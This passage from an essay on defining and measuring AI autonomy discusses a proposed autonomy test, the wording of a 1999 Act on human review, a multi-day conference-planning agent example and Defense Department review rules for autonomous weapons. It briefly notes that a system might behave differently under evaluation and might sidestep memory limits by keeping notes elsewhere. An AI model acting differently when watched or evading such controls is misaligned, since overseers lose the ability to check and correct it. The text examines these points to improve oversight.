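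Chiappetta and Mahari present the test as an unvalidated proposal. They acknowledge that its thresholds are provisional, that human scoring may be unreliable, and that a system could behave differently under evaluation. Their most useful idea is probably to keep the dimensions separate when choosing safeguards. A developer could shorten a system's memory to reduce its temporal commitment, or stop it from starting tasks on its own to reduce its volition. An evaluator then needs to check whether changing the mechanism changed the behaviour as intended, because restricting memory might have little effect on a system that keeps its notes elsewhere.

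### When one instruction starts four days of work

Most of these texts still apply to systems that their authors never saw. Measuring "without human intervention" has become harder. In 1999, one order produced one confirmation, and either an employee had looked at it or nobody had. Now suppose that a manager asks an AI system on Monday to organise a conference. It works until Thursday, takes 2,000 actions and asks for approval three times, before each of three payments. There are at least three ways to measure how autonomous it was:

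- By actions, a person approved 3 out of 2,000, or 0.15%.
- By time, it may have worked for a day or more without anyone checking.
- By consequences, a person approved everything that cost money.

The manager may also have approved the payments after reading only the system's summary. The 1999 Act refers to "review or action by an individual" but doesn't specify how careful the review has to be. If a second AI system checks the payments, no individual has reviewed them, even if that system is more thorough than the manager. Users may also misunderstand when they need to take over from an agent, as some participants did in a study by Shome and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent cite.

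An evaluator can address some of this by reporting several numbers, such as the longest period without a check and the share of irreversible actions that a person approved. These would work for any architecture that keeps a log, but they would not by themselves show whether that person understood what they approved.

The broad texts are the worst at distinguishing cases. The 1999 Act puts the order form and the haggling model in the same category, and the weapons directive can group a target that an officer studied for a day with one she approved in seconds. Each category was a reasonable guide to risk when its members were fairly alike, but when they differ this much, an official can infer little about how a system will behave from its category.

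The Department of Defense partly solves this problem by using a functional definition to decide which autonomous weapons its policy covers, then taking into account how they work when it approves them. Once a weapon has passed senior review, a variant of it needs a new review before development and another before fielding if its algorithms differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The same applies to substantial changes in its mission, targets or environment. Other regulators could copy this rule for AI agents, but they would have to decide how large a change to a model should count, and developers update models far more often than armies replace missiles.
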